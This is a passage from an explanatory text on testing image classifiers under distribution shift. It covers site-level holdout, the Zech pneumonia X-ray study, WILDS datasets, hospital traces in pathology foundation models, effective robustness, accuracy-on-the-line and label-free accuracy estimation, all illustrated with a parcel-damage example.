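**How many repeats.** A second photograph under the same condition shows how many answers change by chance. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the probabilities that the classifier is right about parcel $i$ in a single photograph from camera A and from camera B. If $D_{AB}$ is the expected share of parcels on which one photograph from each camera gives different answers, and $D_{AA}$ and $D_{BB}$ are the same for two photographs from one camera, then

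$$D_{AB}-\frac{D_{AA}+D_{BB}}{2}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-b_i)^2$$

as long as chance affects each photograph independently. The right-hand side is zero if the choice of camera makes no difference to any parcel. Suppose the instability between cameras is 11%, as in the earlier example, and repeats change 4% of answers with camera A and 5% with camera B. Chance then accounts for 4.5 points, and the remaining 6.5 come from real differences between the cameras.

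For this calculation, two photographs of each parcel per condition are enough, and 500 randomly chosen parcels will do. More repeats make the accuracy estimates only slightly more precise. With 92% accuracy and 4% of answers changing between repeats, taking five photographs of every parcel instead of one reduces the standard error by about 12%, while using five times as many parcels reduces it by 55%. Very small tests are of little use. With ten trials per condition, the robot study had a calculated chance of only about 12% of detecting a fall in success from 70% to 40%.

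Photographing a screen is an easy way to show several cameras exactly the same pictures, but it doesn't reproduce many of the effects lighting has on real objects. A screen is flat and produces its own light, so a lamp can't cast a shadow inside a photographed dent or put glare on photographed tape. The displayed picture also contains the noise, blur and compression from the camera that first took it.

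Screens also add patterns such as moiré, the wavy bands that appear when the screen's pixel grid interferes with the camera's. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) describes a program that detects photographs of screens and was wrong on only about six of 450 test images. The ones it missed came from high-quality screens photographed almost straight on, in room light about as bright as the display, so that setup should reduce the patterns. Prints have no pixel grid and their appearance changes with the lamps, but they are still flat, and Yuan's retest shows how much their size can affect the result. The parcel company has real boxes passing through its warehouse daily, so it has little reason to use screens or prints for the final test.

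## Testing at places the training data did not come from

The parcel test varies the cameras and the light, but a second warehouse will also differ in ways nobody thought to list, such as the colour of the floor or the brand of tape. A tester can find out whether such differences matter by reserving all the data from one place for testing.

### Why a random split hides the problem

Suppose a company trains a classifier to detect damaged goods, using photographs from five warehouses. It shuffles the photographs and sets a fifth aside for testing, so every warehouse appears in both the training and test sets. If one warehouse has a green floor and handles mostly damaged returns, a classifier that has learned to associate green floors with damage will do well on the test photographs too. Holding out all of that warehouse's photographs for testing would prevent this, because the classifier could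 not learn the association from them.

A random split can also put near-copies of the training images into the test set. In Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset, the task is to detect tumours in patches cut from scanned slides of lymph-node tissue. The patches are 96 pixels wide and start 32 pixels apart, so neighbours share two-thirds of their pixels. The held-out patches from the training hospitals come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. A high score on them is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work on a new slide, and even weaker evidence that it will work at a new hospital.

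Wildlife cameras cause a similar problem because they take photographs in bursts. In iWildCam, another WILDS dataset, Koh and colleagues kept each burst together when splitting the data. They tested classifiers on photographs that familiar cameras had taken on different days from the training photographs.

What to hold out depends on what will be new when the classifier is in use:

| New in use | Hold out | Example |
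| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | Every image of some patients | Repeat X-rays of one person |
| Device | Every image from some devices | Wildlife cameras in new locations |
| Site | Every image from some sites | Tissue slides from another hospital |
| Period | Every image after some date | Satellite images taken after the training period |

Some weaknesses may appear only when a test considers both place and time. Koh's team trained a land-use classifier on satellite images from before 2013 and tested it on images from 2016 onwards. The gap in accuracy between world regions appeared only on the later images.

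### How many sites a claim needs

If the company will use its classifier only in the second warehouse, it needs test data only from that warehouse. A developer who wants to sell a classifier to any warehouse is making a claim about places where nobody has tested it, so the number of sites in the test data can matter more than the number of photographs.

Suppose accuracy varies between warehouses with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the tester takes $n$ photographs at each of $S$ randomly chosen warehouses. If the average accuracy is $p$, the standard error of its estimate is about

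$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{S}+\frac{p(1-p)}{Sn}}$$

Suppose a classifier's mean accuracy across warehouses, $p$, is 90%, and the standard deviation of its accuracy between warehouses, $\tau$, is 5 points. Testing it on 1,000 photographs from each of three warehouses estimates $p$ with a standard error of 2.9 points. With 100,000 photographs from each, the standard error is still 2.9 points. Testing on 100 photographs from each of 30 warehouses, the same total as in the first case, reduces it to 1.1 points.

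A classifier can also have a good average across sites and still fail at one warehouse. If it meets its requirement at all $S$ randomly chosen sites, the tester can be 95% confident that it would do so at no less than a fraction $0.05^{1/S}$ of all such sites. That is 37% for three sites, 74% for ten and 90% for 29. In practice the sites are rarely a random sample. They tend to be the ones that agreed to share data, which may be better equipped than the rest.

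### Pneumonia detection in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient appeared in both the training and test data. The earlier example of a metal token that revealed which hospital an X-ray came from is from this study.

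The results below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Training data | New patients, same source | Other large hospital | Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

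Each network was trained at one of the two large hospitals and did significantly worse at the other. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but that test set had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The 95% interval for the NIH network there ran from 0.644 to 0.807, so the test could have missed a substantial drop.

The 0.931 in the bottom row is misleading. The same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on the NIH patients, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. The pooled score is higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. Consider a program that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. If $s_+$ is the share of positive X-rays that come from Mount Sinai and $s_-$ is the share of negative ones that come from NIH, and ties count as half, then

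$$\mathrm{AUC}=s_+s_-+\tfrac12\bigl[s_+(1-s_-)+(1-s_+)s_-\bigr]=\frac{s_++s_-}{2}$$

At the hospitals' overall rates, $s_+$ is about 92% and $s_-$ about 80%, which gives an AUC of 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they ranked the images in the pooled test set by hospital alone. A network can therefore raise its score on a pooled test set by recognising the site, which is a good reason to report each site's score separately.

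A network trained to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from was right for 99.95% of NIH X-rays, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. Cropping out the metal token wouldn't have prevented this. When the team divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

#### Changing how common pneumonia was at each hospital

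To test whether networks exploit such differences, the team assembled five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each large hospital. Pneumonia had an overall rate of 5% in all of them, but the split between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC on both hospitals pooled | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
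| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the network scored on the pooled test. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, since the training sets were the same size and had the same overall rate of positive cases. Whether the imbalance made them worse in Indiana is less certain. All four unbalanced networks scored lower there than the balanced one, but with 39 positive cases the intervals overlap, even for the largest difference (0.552–0.730 and 0.645–0.819).

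A network used at only one hospital can still learn this kind of shortcut. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The team noticed the difference in scanners only when they later looked through the images by hand.

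### When several things change at once

A lower score at a new site doesn't show which difference between the sites caused it. Mount Sinai's patients averaged 63 years old and NIH's 47. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department. The labels differed too, because the program that labelled Mount Sinai's reports marked pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility. Moving between these hospitals therefore combined covariate shift, label shift and probably concept shift.

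A new site can also make a classifier look better. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* reports AUCs 5–11% higher on an external test set than on the original data. The paper attributes this to the labels, since the external set had more images on which the human readers agreed.

AUC can miss an important kind of failure because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score at a new hospital is too high by the same amount, AUC stays the same, but a fixed threshold would produce many more false alarms. Zech and colleagues chose a new threshold for each test set so that the network caught 95% of cases, which a hospital couldn't do without labelled X-rays of its own.

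Accuracy may drop at a new site because the images are unfamiliar to the model or because they are harder to classify. Koh and colleagues checked this for Camelyon17 by moving one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training data. Average accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so much of the original drop came from unfamiliarity. A similar check gave a different result for New York police stops, where the task was to predict whether a pedestrian had a weapon. Performance differed greatly between racial groups and between locations, but training on the groups and locations with the worst performance didn't reduce the gaps. Koh's team suspects that the data for those groups was noisier.

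The parcel company could do the same with a few hundred labelled photographs from the second warehouse. If adding them to the training data helps, controlled tests of lighting and cameras can then narrow down the cause. For tissue slides, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues propose simulating measured changes in the dyes, so that a tester can study the effect of staining separately from other differences between hospitals (*A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, 2026).

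### New hospitals and new wildlife cameras

Camelyon17 has 50 slides from five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training data. The fourth is for choosing between versions of the model, which keeps the fifth independent for the final test. Half the patches contain tumour tissue, so guessing scores 50%. Koh and colleagues trained each network ten times with different random numbers. The brackets show the standard deviation between runs:

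| Data used to choose the version | Accuracy, training hospitals | Accuracy, fifth hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out patches from the training hospitals | 98.7% (0.1) | 65.8% (4.9) |
| Patches from the fourth hospital | 93.2% (5.2) | 70.3% (6.4) |

The runs in the top row performed almost identically at the training hospitals but differed widely at the fifth, much as the retina classifiers did on an unfamiliar type of camera. The usual formula for sampling error does not include this variation between training runs. For the 85,054 patches from the fifth hospital, it gives a standard error of 0.16 points around an accuracy of 70.3%. It also treats the patches as independent, although they come from only ten slides.

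A developer who tested only at the fourth hospital would have seen a much smaller drop, because the networks in the bottom row averaged 84.9% there. Koh's team picked the fifth hospital for the final test because its slides looked the most distinctive, so it is a harder case than a typical hospital.

iWildCam has 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras, and the task is to name the animal or recognise that the picture is empty. Koh and colleagues assigned 243 cameras to training, 32 to model selection and 48 to the final test. Their main measure was macro F1. The F1 score for a species is high when the classifier finds most photographs of that species and is usually right when it names it. Macro F1 averages this over all the classes, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

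| Test photographs | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar cameras, different days | 47.0 | 75.7% |
| 32 new cameras, used for model selection | 37.4 | 62.7% |
| 48 new cameras, final test | 31.0 | 71.6% |

Accuracy fell by only 4 points at the 48 new cameras, but macro F1 fell by 16. About a third of the photographs are empty, so a classifier can have respectable accuracy while missing rare animals, which are often the ones ecologists most need to count. Which group of new cameras was harder also depends on the measure. The groups had different proportions of empty photographs and some different species, so even 32 or 48 cameras may not be enough for a stable result.

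These scores come from 2020, and newer networks may do much better. They also overstate how often performance drops sharply at a new site, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with large drops. The researchers tried other shifts, including changes of product category and time period in online reviews, and many of those caused only modest drops.

### Whether pathology models group tissue by hospital or by biology

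Much of the recent work on tissue slides uses pathology foundation models, which are image encoders trained on very large numbers of tissue images. The features these models produce are usually called embeddings. A hospital can leave traces on a slide at many stages. *Adaptive Domain Generalization for Digital Pathology Images* (Walker, 2022) lists the biopsy type, preservative, slice thickness, staining and scanner.

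de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested whether these traces dominate the embeddings. They took 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres, and found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings to each one (its neighbours). Their robustness index is

$$R_{50}=\frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same centre}}$$

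with both counts added up over all patches. If an average of 30 neighbours share a patch's cancer type and 40 share its centre, the index is 0.75. De Jong's team also trained a linear classifier on each model's embeddings to predict the cancer type, and another to predict the centre:

| Model | Robustness index | Accuracy, cancer type | Accuracy, centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% |
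| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 78.6% | 95.7% |

(Virchow2's accuracies are for the shorter of two versions of its embeddings.)

Of the ten foundation models in the study, only Virchow2 had an index above 1. Its embeddings still identified the centre about as well as UNI's did, so a high index doesn't mean that the embeddings contain no information about the centre. The two accuracy columns can't be compared fairly, because some patches may not contain enough tissue detail for anyone to identify the organ.

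Information about the centre in an encoder's output does no harm if the program using that output ignores it. De Jong and colleagues doubt that this is possible in general, because patients differ between centres, so removing the traces of the centre would probably remove some biology too. They also examined the mistakes of a simple classifier that gives each patch the most common class among its neighbours. All five centres supplied breast and colon cancer patches, so for these cancers a fifth of the misleading neighbours should come from the patch's own centre by chance. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. Linear classifiers tended to fail on the same patches, perhaps because they also relied on the centre, or just because those patches were hard.

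#### PathoROB and the studies that followed

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 centres in a benchmark called PathoROB. All 20 models had robustness deficits. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that their scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 on PathoROB's version of the index, which isn't comparable with the earlier one, and that models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692).

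The study appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that led it, the models' features identified the hospital with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital it associated with healthy tissue. Correcting the features afterwards reduced such errors but didn't eliminate them. Aignostics, a company that helped build the benchmark, also uses it to promote its own model, so results from other groups are particularly useful.

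*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) proposes a different measure of how strongly the medical centre shapes the embeddings. The measure ranked 20 models similarly on three benchmarks and closely tracked how much classifiers built on the models relied on shortcuts. This correlation makes it more plausible that the structure of the embeddings matters in practice. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) found that twelve foundation models were more robust than older networks and generalised better to new domains, but that the largest models were often no better than mid-sized ones.

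*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training raised every tested model's PathoROB index by between 0.048 and 0.366, to around 0.9.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance* reported more encouraging results for soft-tissue tumours. It tested seven models in controlled staining and scanning experiments, and some, including Virchow, held up well, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. This is compatible with PathoROB's results because the experiments changed only the stain and the scanner. A different hospital may also cut its tissue differently and see different patients, so a model that does well in the controlled experiments can still fail there.

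### When the classifier refuses an image

Some systems reject images they can't classify reliably. This protects their accuracy but can make them much less useful at a new site. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede et al., 2020) describes this problem in a Google eye-screening system used at 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed patients' retinas, and the system either graded each photograph or rejected it as ungradable. In the first six months, it rejected 21% of 1,838 images.

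Lighting was a major cause of rejected photographs. Pupils widen in the dark, which lets the camera capture more of the retina, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. Patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist, which could mean travelling to another clinic on another day. Nurses found this frustrating when they could see no sign of disease in the photograph.

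Accuracy on the accepted images doesn't reflect any of this. The share of all images that get a correct answer is

$$P(\text{accepted and correct})=P(\text{accepted})\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted})$$

If the system accepts 79% of images and grades 95% of those correctly (the 95% is invented), 75% of all images get a correct grade. Rejections can also cluster in the clinics with the brightest rooms, so an average over all clinics may hide a few where the system is barely usable.

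The parcel company's requirement has the same gap. Suppose the classifier rejects 200 of 1,000 photographs at 100 lux and classifies 760 of the other 800 correctly. Its accuracy on accepted photographs is 95%, slightly above its 94.4% at 500 lux, so it would pass a test that left out the rejected ones. But at 10,000 parcels a day, staff would have to inspect 2,000 by hand. If the company allows the classifier to reject photographs, it should set a maximum rejection rate for each camera and light level, and measure the actual rate in the second warehouse.

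## Comparing scores across tests

One classifier can beat another in a new place simply because it is more accurate everywhere. Suppose classifier A gets 80% of photographs right on an ordinary held-out test and 75% in a new warehouse, while B gets 90% and 76%. B is slightly better in the new warehouse, but its accuracy fell by 14 points and A's by only 5. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), who give these figures in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, would call A the more robust model. A company should still choose B. A developer who wants to know which training technique makes models robust needs a measure that adjusts for the difference in accuracy on the ordinary test.

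### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues first estimate the accuracy under shift that is normal for a model with a given ordinary accuracy. They do this by fitting a straight line to the results of models trained without any technique for improving robustness. Both accuracies are on a logit scale, where an accuracy $p$ becomes $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. On this scale, a gain from 98% to 99% counts about as much as one from 50% to 67%, because both roughly double the odds of a right answer.

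If the line has slope $m$ and intercept $c$, a model with ordinary accuracy $x$ has a predicted accuracy under shift of

$$\beta(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(m\ln\frac{x}{1-x}+c)}}$$

Effective robustness is the model's actual accuracy under shift minus this prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\bigr)$$

Suppose the line has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.5 on the logit scale. An ordinary accuracy of 80% has a logit of 1.386, so the predicted logit under shift is $0.9\times1.386-0.5=0.748$, or an accuracy of 67.9%. If the model scores 72% under shift, its effective robustness is 4.1 points. A second model scores higher on both tests, with 90% ordinary accuracy and 80% under shift, but the line predicts 81.4% under shift, so its effective robustness is −1.4 points.

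A technique can raise effective robustness and still make a model worse. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the modified model's accuracy under shift minus that of the unmodified model. Suppose the 72% model came from one that was exactly on the line:

| | Ordinary accuracy | Predicted under shift | Actual under shift | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
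| Unmodified | 84% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 0 | – |
| Modified | 80% | 67.9% | 72.0% | +4.1 | −1.0 |

The modified model loses less accuracy under shift only because its accuracy was lower to begin with. This happened in a video test where a model got credit for a clip only if it was right on every one of up to 20 similar frames. On that test, networks trained to resist attacks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness.

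To use effective robustness, the parcel company would need to fit its own line, because the slope and intercept differ between distribution shifts. It could train about two dozen ordinary classifiers and test them on the same labelled photographs from the second warehouse.

### Whether gains on synthetic changes carry over

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. In the synthetic conditions, a program had altered the images with corruptions, attacks or a change of artistic style. The natural conditions used unaltered photographs from a different source.

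One natural test was ImageNetV2, the rebuilt ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues introduced in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Another came from *ObjectNet*, in which Barbu, Mayo and colleagues collected photographs of objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, so that a network can't succeed by learning which backgrounds usually go with which objects. Performance on ObjectNet was 40–45% lower than on other benchmarks. Two further tests used single frames from videos.

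If robustness to synthetic changes carried over, models with high effective robustness on one kind of test would have it on the other. The correlations were mostly weak:

| Natural test | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | 0.61 | 0.30 |
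| YTBB-Robust (video frames) | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Even the higher figures don't necessarily mean that training on corruptions would help. Taori and colleagues looked at one model trained on images with altered colour saturation. Changing the saturation lowered its accuracy by 1 point, compared with 12 for an ordinary model, but moving between video frames lowered it by 18 points, compared with 19.

Individual versions of ResNet-50 show the same thing on ImageNetV2. DeepAugment and AugMix are two methods of distorting training images.

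| Training of the ResNet-50 | Ordinary accuracy | Average accuracy on corrupted images | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.77 |
| Standard, another copy | 76.1% | 42.1% | −0.36 |
| With four kinds of corruption | 72.7% | 51.8% | +0.05 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.08 |
| With a billion Instagram images | 81.2% | 54.0% | +1.35 |

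The two standard copies differ by 0.4 points, so the small gains in the next two rows mean little. Extra training data was the main exception, but the gains were small and unreliable. The most accurate model in the study, trained with 300 million additional images, cut the expected drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5, while another model trained on the same collection had slightly negative effective robustness. (These models predate CLIP and similar image-text encoders, whose varied training data helps them under such shifts.)

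*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020) gives a more favourable picture of synthetic changes. It introduced DeepAugment, along with ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects. These are its results for a ResNet-50:

| Change to training | Corruption error (lower is better) | Error on ImageNet-R | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
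| Ten times as much data | 65.8% | 62.8% | 11.4% |
| DeepAugment | 60.4% | 57.8% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6% | 53.2% | 3.9% |

Training on distorted images helped more on ImageNet-R than training on ten times as much data, so robustness to synthetic changes carried over to that natural shift. The extra data helped more on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that an earlier ResNet-50 had misclassified.

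Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and DeepAugment to their own study and largely confirmed the result. The ResNet-50 with both methods had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, but DeepAugment produced none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The two teams therefore disagree mainly about which natural shift to generalise from. Training on distorted images may make a network depend less on texture, which would help with paintings but not with a new set of ordinary photographs. Neither set of photographs is much like the parcel company's second warehouse, so a good score on corrupted images is a reason to test a classifier there but can't replace that test.

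### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness depends on standard models falling close to a line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, checked how often they do, using more than 3,000 trained models that ranged from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They used the probit scale, which is similar to the logit. The fit is given as $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy under shift that the line accounts for:

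| Shift | $R^2$ |
| --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 to a rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, later years and worst region | 0.984 |
| New wildlife cameras, pre-trained models | 0.881 |
| New wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 with ordinary Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

In the experiments where models fell close to the line, training for longer, changing the model's size or adding more data from the same distribution only moved models along the line. A developer facing such a shift can improve accuracy on the shifted data by improving accuracy on data from the original distribution.

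A simple model shows how a line can arise. Let two equally common classes have centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with a normal spread $\sigma$ in every direction, and let a classifier with weights $\theta$ decide by the sign of $\theta\cdot x$. Its accuracy is $\Phi\bigl(\theta\cdot\mu/(\sigma\|\theta\|)\bigr)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let a shift multiply the centres by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and also move the centres a distance $\lambda$ in a random direction $\Delta$. Then

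$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}})+\frac{\lambda}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to $\theta$, so the last term is close to zero and every classifier falls near the same line. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, for example, an ordinary accuracy of 90% becomes 81.5%.

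The model also suggests that the line should fail when a shift changes the shape of the data's spread. Ordinary Gaussian noise does this because it adds the same amount of variance in every direction, while real images vary much more in some directions than in others. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

Camelyon17, the tumour dataset from five hospitals, shows no precise linear relationship between accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at the new one. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. This may be partly because patches from the same slide resemble each other. Making CIFAR-10's test images similar to each other in the same way also increased the scatter.

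### When the relation reverses

The derivation assumes that the shift's direction is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. This assumption fails for the mat. In the earlier calculation, the rule that followed the mat had a better held-out score than the cardboard rule but did far worse where the mat was random, so choosing by held-out score would give the wrong classifier for the second warehouse. Held-out scores are a fair guide to ranking only when the classifiers use such cues to a similar extent.

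Many researchers saw the line as evidence that this rarely happens. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the popular benchmarks mostly lack the kind of shift that would reveal it. If a spurious feature is correlated with the class in the new data too, relying on it still improves accuracy.

In real data, models that score higher on one test sometimes score lower on another. Teney and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases of this on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) introduced CIFAR-10-Neg, a test set of correctly labelled natural images on which better models tend to do worse. For many standard models, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 60% to 80% lowered accuracy on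 CIFAR-10-Neg by about 20 points.

Wrong training labels can also reverse the usual positive relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift. In an experiment in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the colour of handwritten digits was a spurious feature and some training labels were wrong. Among networks that had fitted every wrong label, those with higher ordinary accuracy did worse under shift. With clean labels, or with training stopped early, networks with higher ordinary accuracy did better under shift.

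Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, examined benchmarks where ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift are positively correlated overall, and looked for subsets where the correlation reverses. Their program, OODSelect, searches for a set of test images on which this correlation is as low as possible. They ran the search with one group of models and measured the correlation with other models.

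| Test data | Correlation, all images | Correlation, selected images | Size of selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 0.86 | −0.60 | 55,000 of 71,433 |
| Animals at a new camera location | 0.89 | −0.77 | 1,000 of 6,122 |

Overall accuracy can rise even when accuracy falls on most of the photographs, if the fall is small enough. For example, if a stronger classifier's accuracy is 67% instead of a weaker one's 70% on 70% of the photographs, but 80% instead of 50% on the rest, its overall accuracy is 70.9% instead of 64%.

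A search for bad cases will usually find some, so the selected images don't represent what a hospital would see. But random selections of the same size kept a strong positive correlation. In PACS, a set of objects in different artistic styles, the search found a clear reversal in only about 6% of the images. The X-ray result also follows a medical pattern, since models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. A correlation gives the direction of a change but not its size, so −0.60 could still mean a loss of only a point or two. The parcel company can look for the same problem by comparing its candidate classifiers on each combination of damage and mat.

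### How much of a difference is chance

All of these comparisons use finite test sets, so the scores have sampling error. If a classifier gets 940 of 1,000 photographs right, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.94\times0.06/1000}$, or 0.75 points, and the 95% margin is about 1.5 points either way. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Taori and Miller's teams used for their error bars, avoids the normal approximation and gives a 95% interval of roughly 92.3% to 95.4%.

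The margin of error for the difference between two scores is larger than for either score alone, because both scores vary. If accuracy is 94% on 1,000 photographs from camera A and 92% on 1,000 photographs of other parcels from camera B, the fall is 2 points with a margin of about 2.2. That result is consistent with anything from no fall to a fall of about 4 points, which would exceed the company's 3-point limit.

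How much precision the company gains by photographing the same parcels with both cameras depends on how many answers change. Let $b$ be the share of parcels that go from right to wrong and $g$ the share that go from wrong to right. Each parcel contributes 1, −1 or 0 to the fall, so the fall is $b-g$ and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+g-(b-g)^2}{n}}$$

With $b$ at 3% and $g$ at 1%, the fall is again 2 points, but the margin with 1,000 pairs is only 1.2 points. The same formula applies when comparing two classifiers on one set of photographs.

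If the measured fall is 2 points, the company needs about 1,070 pairs, or 3,520 separate photographs per camera, to show with 95% confidence (one-sided) that the true fall is below 3 points. It should plan for more, because if the true fall is 2 points, the measured fall will be higher about half the time, and a test of that size will then fail. For an 80% chance of passing in that case, it needs about 2,450 pairs, or 8,040 separate photographs per camera.

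Effective robustness is even less precise, because an error in ordinary accuracy also changes the prediction. In the worked example, each point of error in the 80% figure changes the predicted 67.9% by about 1.2 points. With 1,000 images in each test, the effective robustness of 4.1 points has a 95% margin of error of about ±4.1 points, even if the line is exactly right.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

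Labelling thousands of parcels is slow, but collecting unlabelled photographs from the second warehouse takes almost no effort. Several methods are meant to estimate accuracy from these photographs alone.

The simplest method uses the classifier's average confidence as the estimate of its accuracy, which is right only if confidence still matches accuracy after the shift. Another method trains several classifiers and measures how often they agree. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when networks' accuracies on the ordinary and shifted tests fall close to a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree fall close to a line with almost the same slope and intercept. A developer can therefore fit the line to agreement, which needs no labels, and use it to convert ordinary accuracy into an estimate for the new place. When the accuracies fit a line poorly, the agreement rates did too,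 so a poor fit for agreement gives some warning that the estimate can't be trusted.

Agreement can rank models well even when their confidence is poorly calibrated. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared two shifted datasets and found that agreement ranked models slightly better on the one with worse calibration (a rank correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.926). But a good ranking doesn't guarantee that the estimated accuracies are close to the true ones.

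All these methods can miss a shortcut that the classifiers share. If every classifier relies on the mat and the second warehouse puts mats down at random, accuracy drops to 50%. But the classifiers still agree with each other, are as confident as before, and call half the parcels damaged, as they did in the first warehouse.

An outside model could provide a second opinion. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use CLIP for this in a method called FRAP:

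1. They rescale CLIP's probabilities, which are nearly equal for all classes, until they resemble the classifier's on the unlabelled images.
2. For each image, they average the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. They score how well the classifier's own probabilities match this average.
4. They count low-scoring images as errors, using a threshold set on labelled images from the original distribution.

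FRAP's estimates were off by 6.53 points on average, compared with 6.72 for the next-best method, and it was the most accurate on six of 18 datasets. With SigLIP in place of CLIP, the average error was 7.32 points, more than twice the parcel company's tolerance. The classifier influences its own reference through both the rescaling and the average, so a confidently wrong classifier can pull the reference towards its mistakes. CLIP also may not be good at recognising dented boxes.

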